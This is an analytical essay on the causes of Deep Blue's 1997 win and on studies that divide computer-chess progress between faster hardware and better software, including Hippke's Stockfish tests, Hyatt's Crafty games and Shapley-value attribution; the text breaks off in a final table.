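The team could have measured at least some of the contributions with an ablation, by switching off the extensions or reducing the evaluation to a count of pieces, then playing the weakened machine against the full one. Berliner's group had done much the same with Hitech and Lotech. Campbell and colleagues report no such match for Deep Blue. According to Hsu, the full 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov.

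### The rival explanations of 1997

IBM's publicity was mainly about the computer. One promotional text began, "The power behind Deep Blue is an IBM RS/6000 SP system". It also mentioned expert knowledge, but as a way to analyze more possible solutions. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, reports that IBM asked on its match website whether the machine used artificial intelligence, and answered "no". Korf objected that alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function was one of the oldest techniques in AI, and suspected that IBM, which saw the matches as marketing, was avoiding a label with a poor reputation. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a history page on the company's website, still attributes the machine's skill to brute-force computing power, although it also mentions the better evaluation function and the extra grandmasters who advised the team before the rematch.

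*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), published in *Communications of the ACM* that August, contains separate essays with two opposing explanations of the match. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commented on the games for the audience in New York, thought Deep Blue had shown that "brute calculating ability" could beat the best human player. He also thought Kasparov had prepared badly and had not understood the machine's weaknesses, but that a machine would have won sooner or later anyway.

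Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge with most of Deep Blue's improvement since 1996, and several people close to the match agreed. The Deep Blue team told the New York Times that better evaluation was the main reason for the improvement, though the extra speed had helped. Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, said the secret was the programming. The commercial program Fritz, which Friedel described as 1,000 times less powerful than Deep Blue, had found 80% of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the others after six or eight hours, but never found about 1%.

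Friedel's comparison is weaker evidence for programming than it sounds. Many moves in a chess game are easy to find, so two programs of very different strength can agree on most of them. And six to eight hours is 120 to 160 times the three minutes that Deep Blue usually had. If Fritz needed that much longer to find most of the difficult moves, then more computation was enough to find them. Only the last 1%, a handful of moves, suggests something that Fritz lacked altogether.

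### An extra half ply

Simon and Munakata supported their view with a calculation. Deep Blue had become about twice as fast between the matches. They estimated that each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by four or five, after allowing for alpha-beta and the selective parts of the search. If each ply multiplies the work by b, a machine that is s times faster can search

log s / log b

plies deeper in the same time. For s = 2 this gives 0.5 ply when b is 4, and 0.43 when b is 5. Simon and Munakata thought such a small gain could not explain how differently the machine now played, and so looked for most of the improvement in its knowledge.

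The builders' own figures support the first part of this argument:

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer nodes | 36 | 30 |
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, per chip | 1.6 to 2 million | 2 to 2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50 to 100 million | 100 to 200 million |
| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Deep Blue's score against Kasparov | 2 out of 6 | 3½ out of 6 |

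Hsu, Campbell and Hoane had estimated in *Deep Blue System Overview* (1995) that each extra ply multiplies the work by six. At that rate, doubling the speed adds only 0.39 ply.

The half ply of depth that Deep Blue gained from its extra speed may have contributed more than Simon and Munakata allowed. Belle's self-play experiments gave a figure of 200 rating points per ply, so half a ply could add up to 100 points. Deep Blue's score of 33% in 1996 corresponds to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's, and its 58% in 1997 to one about 60 points above, an improvement of about 180 points. Speed could then account for as much as half of the improvement, though the true share is probably lower because self-play tends to exaggerate how much an extra ply helps against people.

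Their argument also credits knowledge, by elimination, with everything that speed cannot explain. That includes luck and changes in Kasparov's preparation and form. It may also include improvements to search, since the new chip could generate some kinds of attacking moves directly and used this to discard irrelevant moves near the end of a line. Simon and Munakata counted Deep Blue's deep, narrow searches as evidence of chess knowledge, but someone else might credit them to search.

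They were writing before the team had published a full description of Deep Blue, so they had to guess at some of its contents. For instance, they supposed that the opening book probably held tens of thousands of game trees. Their most important guess, that Deep Blue adjusted the weights in its evaluation function to the kind of position on the board, was correct. A program on the main node set many of these weights before each search.

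Simon had favored knowledge-guided search for four decades, since working on the selective program with Newell and Shaw. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In the 1997 essay, Simon and Munakata expected that recognizing familiar situations would gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main way of building strong systems. This history does not affect the calculation, but it may have made knowledge seem the natural explanation for whatever speed did not explain. IBM's publicity credited a computer that the company was selling.

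### From speed to completeness

The strongest support for Simon and Munakata comes from what the team did between the matches. After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues judged the machine's searching ability acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time designing, testing and tuning the new evaluation function. They left the code that divided the search among the chips largely unchanged. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

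One of Hsu's original aims with Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Speed made Deep Thought a strong tournament player, but a match gives a human opponent time to find a program's weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz 4–0 this way in 1984, although Hsu considered the two about equal in strength. Hsu thought that Kasparov did the same in the last two games of the 1996 match. The team's first priority for the new chip was to include as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, and speed came second. This knowledge was to include the ideas in chess books and corrections for odd mistakes that only computers made.

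The shift had begun before the 1996 match. In 1995, Hsu and colleagues wrote that experience with Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine, showed that the hardware had to fill gaps in long-range chess knowledge. Deep Thought 2's circuits could not recognize bishops of opposite colors, which make a draw much more likely. The team had added a correction in software, but it slowed the machine and caused errors where software and hardware met.

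Deep Blue's evaluation function was built into its chip, but the weights were adjustable, so the team could keep tuning it. One automatic method compared the program's choices with expert play and suggested that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low. The team raised them before the rematch and found some evidence that play improved. It also changed weights between games in New York, so Kasparov did not always face exactly the same program.

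Evaluation is a likely source of much of Deep Blue's improvement, because the search code hardly changed and the speed doubled, but the evaluation function was largely new. The team's effort alone wouldn't show this, since a small change in evaluation can take months, while adding chips may take much less effort and improve the results more.

### Judging a machine by its style

Simon and Munakata gave considerable weight to grandmasters' impressions that Deep Blue now played differently, and especially that it adapted its play to the position. Kasparov had the same impression. In game 2, Deep Blue declined a line that won material at once and instead played a quiet bishop move, Be4, that kept Kasparov's pieces shut in. Kasparov thought only the best players in the world could find such a move, and suggested that a person might have intervened.

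Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, gave a simpler explanation. Deep Blue's search at first favored winning the material with its queen, but deeper search lowered the score of that move. The program was designed to search longer when its preferred move turned out worse than expected, and here it took about 15 minutes instead of the usual three. It then found that Be4 kept the advantage without giving Kasparov compensation. The move looked like understanding, and everything needed to find it was within reach of the program's search. But the evaluation function still had to judge correctly how much Kasparov's active pieces would be worth against the lost material, and Schaeffer and Plaat admired how well it did this.

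An earlier move shows that style can mislead. In an interview broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014), Campbell recalled that Deep Blue was losing near the end of game 1 and had found a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a completely different one at the last second. By one account, a bug caused the switch, and Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence.

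### The change over one year and the level reached

Simon and Munakata's half ply covers only the improvement from 1996 to 1997, so it does not explain how a machine came close to the world champion's level. The same formula gives a much larger gain over a longer period. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second when it lost to Kasparov in 1989, and Deep Blue averaged 126 million in 1997, 180 times as many. If each extra ply multiplies the work by four or five, that speedup adds 3.2 to 3.7 plies.

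The builders had made a forecast from speed alone. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov about 350 rating points above Deep Thought in 1989. They added 200 points because Kasparov had studied its games, and estimated that a gap of 550 points would take three more plies to close. At six times the work for each ply, the machine would need

700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions per second.

The 1996 machine searched 50 to 100 million positions per second, slower than the forecast speed, and lost. The 1997 machine came close to that speed and won narrowly. The forecast was remarkably accurate for one that extended a trend from much slower machines. Its accuracy supports Seirawan's view that calculation took the machine to Kasparov's level.

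Knowledge had also grown since 1989, and it could have contributed a lot despite the agreement. Campbell and colleagues count four groups of evaluation features in Deep Thought and 38 in the 1997 Deep Blue. The forecast may have been right because this knowledge made up for smaller gains from search at greater depth. Hsu and colleagues did not rely entirely on the forecast. In 1995 they planned a machine with 1,024 chips that would search about a billion positions per second, far above the target, but they never built it.

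Hsu called speed apparently necessary but perhaps not enough in his slides about the chip, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. This fits both comparisons. Without roughly the speed it had, Deep Blue probably could not have played Kasparov on equal terms. Once it was close to his level, further gains depended more on removing the weaknesses Kasparov had exploited.

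### Chess chips at the speed of a PC

A hardware bug allowed something closer to a controlled test. In early 1997 the team had a new chip that ran at 70% of its clock speed and a tenth to a fifth of its normal efficiency. This reduced it to 7% to 14% of full speed, about as fast as the best commercial chess programs on a personal computer with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro processor. Hsu reports that the single chip played ten games against two of the leading commercial programs and won all ten. He calculated with 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs.

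The team played another 30 games, some with a single chip and some with Deep Blue Jr., a smaller, single-node version of the machine. Over all 40 games the chess chips scored 95%, which Hsu translated into an advantage of 300 to 500 points. Only the first ten games compare the programs at about the same speed, since Deep Blue Jr. was far faster than a personal computer.

Those ten games suggest that much of Deep Blue's strength came from something other than the number of positions it searched. The chip's evaluation function is the obvious candidate, because the games used a single slowed chip without the large parallel machine. But Hsu warned against treating the result as a measure of general playing strength, because the chip repeatedly exploited the same serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs.

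The chip also did more computation per position, even when both machines searched at the same speed. At 7% to 14% of its normal speed, it examined between 140,000 and 350,000 positions per second. If an ordinary processor would have needed 40,000 instructions for each position, matching the chip would have taken 5.6 to 14 billion instructions per second, many times what a 180 MHz processor could execute. The 40,000 is an upper estimate, but even a tenth of it would have been a heavy load for the personal computer. A commercial programmer who knew all 8,000 of Deep Blue's features therefore could not have added them to Fritz without slowing it down. The test separates the effect of knowledge from that of the number of positions searched, but not from that of the hardware.

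Before each match, the team also tested a single-node machine with 24 chips against grandmasters. The 1996 version scored 2½ out of 6 against three grandmasters, including two losses to Benjamin, which helped persuade the team to hire him. The 1997 version scored 3 out of 4 against two others. Both versions had the same number of chips, and each chip was only about 25% faster in 1997, so most of any real improvement must have come from the new design. But ten games against five different opponents cannot show how large the improvement was.

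The 1997 version also won more than three-quarters of the points against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu estimated from this that its strength was above 2700, among the top ten players in the world. The smaller machine searched 20 to 30 million positions per second, compared with 50 to 100 million for the full machine that lost to Kasparov in 1996. If his estimate is right, the new evaluation function made up for a much slower search. However, Hsu does not say how many games the estimate is based on, and these were training games against colleagues rather than a title match.

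### Six games against one player

All the explanations assume that the 1997 result measured Deep Blue's strength reasonably well. Deep Blue scored two wins, three draws and one loss, or 58% of the points. With each draw counted as half a point, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 86%. Deep Blue could therefore have been anywhere from about 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov to about 310 points stronger. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 for Deep Blue, against Kasparov's rating of 2815, but said that no one should take it too seriously.

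The improvement between the matches is even harder to measure, because both scores are uncertain. Deep Blue's score rose by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21, so the results alone don't rule out chance. The evidence for a real improvement comes more from the changes to the machine, the test games and the opinions of experts who saw both matches.

Among those experts, Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played better chess than Deep Blue but had failed to use his opportunities. They credited Deep Blue's greater speed and extensive tuning, and blamed Kasparov's poor preparation and choice of openings. Kasparov had expected a stronger version of the commercial programs, and chose quiet, unfamiliar openings meant to expose a computer's weaknesses. This worked in game 1, but in later games it took him away from the positions he played best.

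Kasparov's mistakes contributed to both of Deep Blue's wins. In game 2, he resigned in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn by forcing an endless series of checks. Deep Blue also missed the draw, because the line went a few plies beyond its search. In game 6, he made a well-known opening mistake on the seventh move, probably by playing two moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves. If Kasparov had played on and drawn game 2, with the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3.

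## How much of the later progress in chess came from faster hardware?

Nobody could test Deep Blue's software on a different computer, because its designers had put much of it into special chips. But with software written for ordinary computers, a programmer can run a 1995 program on a 2010 machine, or slow a modern program to the speed of an old one, and measure the difference in Elo points. Several people have done this, while others have compared historical ratings with the speed of the machines. Their estimates range from software producing slightly more than half of the progress to hardware producing about two-thirds of it, and one statistical study links 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power.

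### Two matches to separate three causes

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a careful version of such an experiment. He wanted to know how easily software improves, and thought that chess progress had three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

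Adaptation matters because programmers write for the machines they have. A technique that helps only after a million positions per move would have been useless on a machine that could search 10,000, and few programmers would have looked for it. On a modern machine it may add many rating points. That gain depends on both the technique and the machine, so it can't be credited to either alone. In *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a programmer of Cray Blitz likewise distinguished pure hardware gains, pure software gains and hybrid ones. Cray Blitz used the Cray's vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, for features that would have taken too much time on an ordinary computer.

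For Christiano's experiment, the experimenter takes an old program and a new one, each among the best of its time, and a typical machine from each period. The programs then play two matches:

- In the old-machine match, the old program runs on its own machine, and the experimenter finds out how little computing the new program needs to beat it.
- In the new-machine match, the new program runs on its own machine, and the experimenter finds out how much computing the old program needs to beat it.

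In Christiano's example, the new program might need only 1% of the old machine's computing power to play at the old level, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's power to play at the modern level. Software would then have become 100 times more efficient at the old level and 10,000 times more efficient at the modern level. Adaptation to bigger computers would account for the extra factor of 100.

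The old-machine match somewhat understates what programmers could do, because they stopped writing for slow machines long ago. Other details can make the match overstate it. Christiano wanted the new program to use no more memory than the old machine had, and no large opening books or endgame tables. Ideally, it would also use no knowledge that its developers had gained with more computing power than the old program's developers had.

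Stockfish, an open-source program, has been at or near the top of computer chess since the early 2010s. Its developers test their changes by running thousands of fast games, and they could not have tried so many changes without modern machines. Some of what looks like software progress therefore came from the faster hardware they used to develop the program.

### A 2016 program on machines of the 1990s

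Much of the testing for old machines had already been done when Christiano wrote. In August 2020 Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions. Hippke (2021) recalls in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* that with no more computing power than a good home computer of 1997, a 300 MHz Pentium II, Stockfish 8 was still rated about 3,000, higher than Kasparov when he lost to Deep Blue. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486-DX4, a processor available in 1994.

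In 2021 Hippke repeated the work with better documentation. The starting point was a rating of 3,302 from a large independent rating list, at about 17.5 million positions per move. Stockfish 8 then played a copy of itself that had half as much time. Hippke subtracted the measured loss, halved the time again, and continued for 12 halvings. Every fourth step gives this picture:

| Positions per move | Rating | Loss over four halvings | Average loss per halving |
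|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 | 24 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 403 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 | 225 |

A doubling of speed added about nine times as many points at the bottom of this range as at the top. The measured gains from individual doublings were noisy, and the curve differs between programs. In a similar test of the program Houdini 3, the gain from a doubling fell below 70 points only beyond 4 million positions per move, while for Stockfish 8 it was already below 70 by about 1 million. Several of the studies below multiply a number of doublings by a fixed number of points, so their results depend heavily on where in the range that number came from.

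Hippke also matched speeds to years differently. The 2020 estimate had relied on general measures of processor speed, while the new one used reports of how fast Stockfish 8 ran: 6,200 positions per second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and 71 million on a fast desktop processor from 2021. This moved the date at which Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time reached that level on home computers only in about 2006, so better software would have made it possible about ten years earlier, rather than the 15 years first estimated. Hippke thought the speeds for most years before 2000 could still be wrong by a factor of a few.

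Stockfish 8 looks weaker on old machines than it could have been, because nobody had adapted it to them and because self-play tends to exaggerate the effect of having less time. On the other hand, these ratings come from games between computers, so "Kasparov's level" is a rough label. But Deep Blue examined so many more positions that even large errors would not close the gap. It examined about 23 billion in three minutes, while Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2,800 when examining 68,300. If Hippke's figure were too low by a factor of 100, Deep Blue would still have examined more than 3,000 times as many.

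### An old program on a new machine

The new-machine match was much harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first considered Fritz, the strongest commercial program of 1997, but found no way to connect versions from before 2001 to modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had won the 1992 world championship. Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern computer, it lost all 1,000 fast games it played against a current version of Stockfish.

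A score of zero sets a lower limit on the gap between two programs, here very roughly 1,100 points by the Elo formula, but no upper limit, so Hippke could not tell how much the modern computer had helped Rebel. Slowing Stockfish down until the games became close would have been easy, but it would have repeated the old-machine match. Giving Rebel enough extra time to catch up would have taken more computing power than Hippke had. Hippke did get a usable result from two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart, but that interval is too short to replace the comparison Christiano had asked for.

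Christiano later provisionally concluded from further graphs by Hippke that, measured at the 1995 standard of play, hardware had improved far more than software. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world championship, with Stockfish 8, which predates Stockfish's use of neural-network evaluation. He estimated that a team with modern algorithms could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing than the winner, and that a team with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less.

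Christiano added that measuring against the 2015 standard of play would give the opposite impression, because almost no amount of computing would bring a 1995 program up to it. Rebel's 1,000 losses are consistent with this, although Hippke tried only one setting. The factor of 50 is smaller than the gap between Stockfish 8 and Deep Blue might suggest. Christiano thought a comparison with Deep Blue would give a much more extreme ratio, and chose Fritz because it ran on a more ordinary machine.

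### Crafty, 1995 and 2010

Robert Hyatt (2010), posting as "bob" in *Final results* on TalkChess, had made a simpler measurement a decade earlier with Crafty, a program he had been developing since the mid-1990s. Hyatt tested the 1995 and 2010 versions on the same machine, with the same opponents, starting positions and time limits. Each version played about 60,000 games. The 2010 version was 360 points stronger, with a margin of error of a few points.

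Hyatt estimated the hardware gain from how much faster machines had become and how many rating points each doubling of speed added. The 1995 version searched 20,000 positions per second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core Intel processor from 2010. Because parallel search wastes some work, Hyatt counted the six cores as 4.5, which gave a speedup of about 1,100, or roughly ten doublings. Hyatt then halved the 1995 version's normal time, and halved it again, while its opponents kept all of theirs. It lost 76 points after the first halving and another 88 after the second. At about 80 points per doubling, ten doublings add 800 points, roughly twice the gain from software.

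The games against other programs avoid the main weakness of self-play. The extrapolation is less reliable, because Hyatt measured only two halvings of speed and assumed the same average loss for all ten. Hyatt suspected that the losses would grow at lower speeds, which would make the hardware share even larger, but could not find opponents weak enough to test this. Hyatt did not fully trust either the 360 or the 800 figure, and expected any correction to affect both about equally.

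Don Dailey, another chess programmer, had already used Hyatt's interim results to argue the opposite in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, which he posted as "Don". He pointed out that Crafty had fallen behind. Two versions of it had finished third and fourth at a 1996 championship, but by 2010 it was about 300 points weaker than Rybka, the leading program. If the question is about chess programs in general, those 300 points should also be credited to software.

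| | Hyatt | Dailey |
|---|---|---|
| Software gain | 360 points | 377 + 300 = 677 points |
| Speedup of hardware | 1,024 times | 1,500 times |
| Value of a doubling | 80 points | 60 points |
| Hardware gain | 800 points | about 630 points |
| Larger contributor | Hardware, by about 2 to 1 | Software, by a little |

Dailey used Hyatt's raw figure of 1,500 for the speedup, before the correction for parallel search. The two reached different conclusions mainly because Dailey measured the best software available rather than a single program, and assumed that each doubling of speed added fewer rating points. Hyatt was reluctant to credit Rybka with the full 300-point lead over Crafty, but later accepted that Crafty was probably 200 to 300 points behind. With Hyatt's other figures, this would raise the software gain to between 560 and 660 points, slightly less than the gain from hardware.

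Dailey and Hyatt also disagreed about which machines to compare. Dailey objected that a 90 MHz Pentium was not the most powerful computer of 1995, while the six-core processor was close to the best of 2010. He had found a speedup of only about 100 for Rebel on a single processor, or 800 with eight processors. Hyatt replied that if the most powerful machine counts, the comparison should begin with Deep Blue or a Cray supercomputer, and then hardware had not improved at all. He compared Intel PCs because almost everyone in computer chess used one in both years. This is a reasonable way to compare the machines people used, but it doesn't measure progress in the best hardware available.

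### A phone against a desktop computer

*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), an article for the chess company ChessBase, describes a match between new software on a slow machine and old software on a fast one. Albert Silver had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. To test this, he ran Komodo 8, a leading program of 2014, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, on a modern four-core desktop computer.

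Silver measured the handicap by running Komodo on both devices from the opening position to a depth of 20 plies. The phone took about 50 times as long. The programs then played three openings twice each, switching colors, with 15 minutes per side and ten extra seconds per move. Silver entered the moves by hand, so there were only six games. Komodo won four and drew two.

At 60 points per doubling, a 50-fold handicap should lower a program's rating by about 340 points, so even an equal score would have pointed to a large improvement in software. The result agrees with a rating list that compares programs on a single core, where Komodo 8 was about 500 points ahead of Shredder 9, a slightly older version than the one in the match. Six games are too few to measure Komodo's advantage precisely, and the standard formula for the error of a match score gives a range from about 25 points to several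 hundred.

Readers raised other objections. One argued that phones were only eight to ten times slower than desktop computers, but another had timed a chess program on both and found the phone 41 times slower. A 2006 program may also have made poor use of a 2014 processor, which would reduce Shredder's real advantage. This is an example of the adaptation that Christiano later described. ChessBase sold Komodo, so it had an interest in the outcome.

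Still, the match is good evidence against the claim that prompted it. If processors had doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have become about 40 times faster in eight years. Shredder ran on hardware about 50 times faster than its opponent's and clearly lost. Software therefore probably contributed more than hardware to the best programs' gains in strength between 2006 and 2014.

### Reading the split from historical records

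Other researchers used records of past results rather than new games. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated total progress and subtracted the likely contribution of hardware. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Grace called the estimates of the hardware effect very noisy, but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

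The noise comes mainly from uncertainty about how many rating points a doubling of processor speed adds. Grace found estimates from close to zero up to 60. If machines double in speed every two years, then at 60 points per doubling, hardware contributes 30 of the 50 points gained each year, or 60%. At 30 points per doubling, it contributes 15, or 30%. The method credits software with the remainder, so any error in hardware's share produces an equal and opposite error in software's.

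Grace also describes an error that is easy to make with historical data. David Levy and Monroe Newborn noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for every additional ply that faster hardware allowed them to search. They took this as support for the estimate of 200 points per ply. But that inference holds only if software contributed almost nothing over those 11 years, which Grace finds implausible. On equal hardware, for example, a later version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the version that led in 2006.

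When hardware and software change at the same time, ratings alone cannot show how much each contributed. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published a rating list since 1984. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress on it up to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal improvement. Grace had attributed that jump to the association's move to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and to the new program Deep Rybka 3, which took the lead at the same time. Other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large jump that year, so at least part of the Swedish jump came from Rybka.

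The largest hardware figure comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected ratings and speeds for programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that. They fitted a straight line to 31 observations:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power),

with computing power measured in positions per second. Each tenfold increase goes with 242 more points, or 73 per doubling. At Deep Blue's average speed in 1997, the line gives a rating of about 3,040, some 165 points above Hsu's estimate from the match. An error of that size is typical for this line.

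Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attributed the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms that did not depend on computing power. But the 88% measures how closely the ratings lie to the fitted line, not the share of progress that hardware caused. If machines double in speed every two years, each doubling adds 40 rating points, and better software adds another 20 points a year, then hardware and software contribute equally. Yet a plot of ratings against speed will show a gain of 80 points per doubling and an almost perfect fit, because the line also includes the software gains.

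The equation has no term for time, which could have captured some of the steady progress in software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing power. In an appendix, they compare changes from one observation to the next, which removes much of the common trend. The estimated gain per tenfold increase in computing power then falls from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explains only 3% of the variation. This test is demanding, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, but it leaves little support for a hardware share near 88% in chess.

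Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware. A faster move generator raises it on the same machine, while added chess knowledge may lower it. Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power caused better performance, partly because people kept paying for bigger machines, which they would probably not have done if the extra power did not help. They admit that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on chess computers fell.

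Tom Adamczewski's 2022 analysis, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*, reached a ratio like Hyatt's. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) report in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Adamczewski examined the improvement in chess programs at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software, though they later describe hardware's lead in such studies as slight. Clock speed is a narrow definition of hardware, because processors have also gained cores and do more work in each cycle. An analysis that holds only clock speed constant may credit those gains to software and so understate hardware's share.

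### Why the answers differ

An experimenter can change the program or the machine while holding the other fixed. In the historical records both improved together, so fitting a line to them attributes to computing power any software progress that kept pace with it. This helps to explain why Thompson and colleagues arrived at a higher figure than Hyatt's games or Silver's match would suggest. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Grace also worked from records and attributed only about half of the progress to hardware, less than the two-thirds Hyatt found in controlled games.

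The standard of play matters at least as much. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, for programs that classify images, the computing needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computing needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. Older methods can reach an easy target with enough computing, so better algorithms save relatively little. Older methods need enormous amounts to reach a hard target, so almost all the credit there goes to algorithms. Christiano's factor of 50 for chess applies to the standard of play in 1995. Silver's match was played at a level that no program had reached in 1995, where an extra doubling of computing helped an old program less.

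The studies also cover different years. Teams bought larger and larger machines until Deep Blue, and Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess computers has fallen since. A record that begins in 1957 includes four decades in which both speed per dollar and spending rose, while Silver's comparison begins in 2006. Shifting the period by even a few years can change the result. Another contributor to *Hardware vs Software* objected to measuring progress over a decade that included the arrival of Rybka, an unusually strong program. Software's share of the progress would have been smaller over a decade that ended just before Rybka.

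## Why can the same results support different shares of credit?

Hyatt and Dailey disagreed partly because they used different figures. Two people can also disagree when they accept exactly the same measurements. Suppose an experimenter runs an old and a new chess program on an old and a new machine, and rates all four combinations on one scale. These numbers are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine |
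|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2200 |
| New program | 2100 | 2500 |

The new machine alone adds 200 points and the new program alone adds 100. Together they add 500. The 200 points beyond the sum of the separate gains are the interaction. They might come from an evaluation function that was too slow to be worth using on the old machine.

### The order of counting

If hardware is counted first, moving the old program to the new machine raises the rating from 2000 to 2200, and installing the new program then raises it to 2500. Hardware gets 200 of the 500 points, or 40%, and software gets 60%. If software is counted first, it gets 100 points, or 20%, and hardware gets 80%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because each credits the second change with the whole interaction, which is the 200 points gained only by combining the new program with the new machine.

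An interaction can also be negative, meaning that two changes together add less than the sum of their separate gains. In Berliner's experiment with Hitech and Lotech, extra knowledge seemed to add less when the program searched deeper. In such cases, each change gets more credit if it is counted first.

Ablations have a related problem, because they measure each component's contribution as if it had been added last. In the invented table, removing the new program loses 300 points and removing the new machine loses 400. The two losses add up to 700 points, or 140% of the gain they are supposed to explain.

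### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It gives each cause the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the causes can be counted. In the invented table, hardware adds 200 points if counted first and 400 if counted second, so it gets 300, or 60%. Software gets 200, or 40%. With only two causes, the rule splits the interaction equally between them.

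Erdil and Besiroglu used the rule to divide progress in image classification among algorithms, computing power and training data. Three causes can be counted in six orders. The calculation also needs results for combinations that nobody had tried, such as the algorithms of 2012 with the computing power of a decade later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated these with a formula fitted to published results, and warned that it might be unreliable far from the data. Some of the shares they found for pairs of well-known image classifiers were:

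| From | To | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Every row uses the same rule, but algorithms' share of the credit ranges from 25% to 71% because the starting and finishing points differ. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms were about as important as computing power overall, and more important in the early years.

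The argument for the Shapley value is that it is provably the only rule that meets a certain set of requirements, including that the shares add up to the whole gain and that causes with identical effects get identical shares. These requirements are sensible, but people can reasonably prefer others. One could report the interaction separately, which in the invented table gives 40% to hardware, 20% to software and 40% to the two jointly. One could also divide the interaction in proportion to the separate gains, which gives hardware 67%. More games between the programs could not show which rule is right, so the choice is a convention.

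The Shapley value also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose that the new program has a better search and a better evaluation function, and that the 200 extra points appear only when both run on the new machine. If the search, the evaluation function and the machine count as three separate causes, each gets a third of those 200 points. Listing the two software parts separately therefore raises software's total share from 40% to 47%, although no rating has changed.

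### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and chose a good consumer processor from each year that cost less than about $1,000. Stockfish examined 10 million positions per second on the older processor and 78 million on the newer one, roughly eight times as many.

Hippke then varied the two versions' thinking times in games against each other. With eight times as much computation, Stockfish 3 made up 189 rating points. It needed about 32 times as much to match the other version. The software gap was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests of one version against another. Hippke divided 189 by each figure, getting 50% and 30%, and concluded that computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

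That calculation gives hardware's share of total progress only if the 379 points already include the benefit of faster hardware, and they do not. The figure matches a rating list in Banks's *Stockfish 14 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15*, posted in August 2021. Stockfish 13 is rated 3,543 and Stockfish 3 is rated 3,164, both on four processors with the same thinking time. CCRL, the volunteer group behind the list, requires testers to time a standard program on their own machines and adjust the thinking time to match a reference processor, the Intel i7-4770K, which Hippke also chose for 2013. The 379 points therefore measure the gain from software on equal hardware.

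The total gain has to include both software and hardware. If the two gains simply add up, the total is 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware's share is 33%. Hippke's fraction is useful, but it measures how much of the software gap eight years of faster hardware could make up for, not hardware's share of progress. Treated as a share, it would reach 100% with 32 times the computation and leave nothing for software, even though the software gap would be as large as before.

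| Calculation | Result for hardware |
|---|---|
| 189 points as a fraction of the 379-point software gap | 50% |
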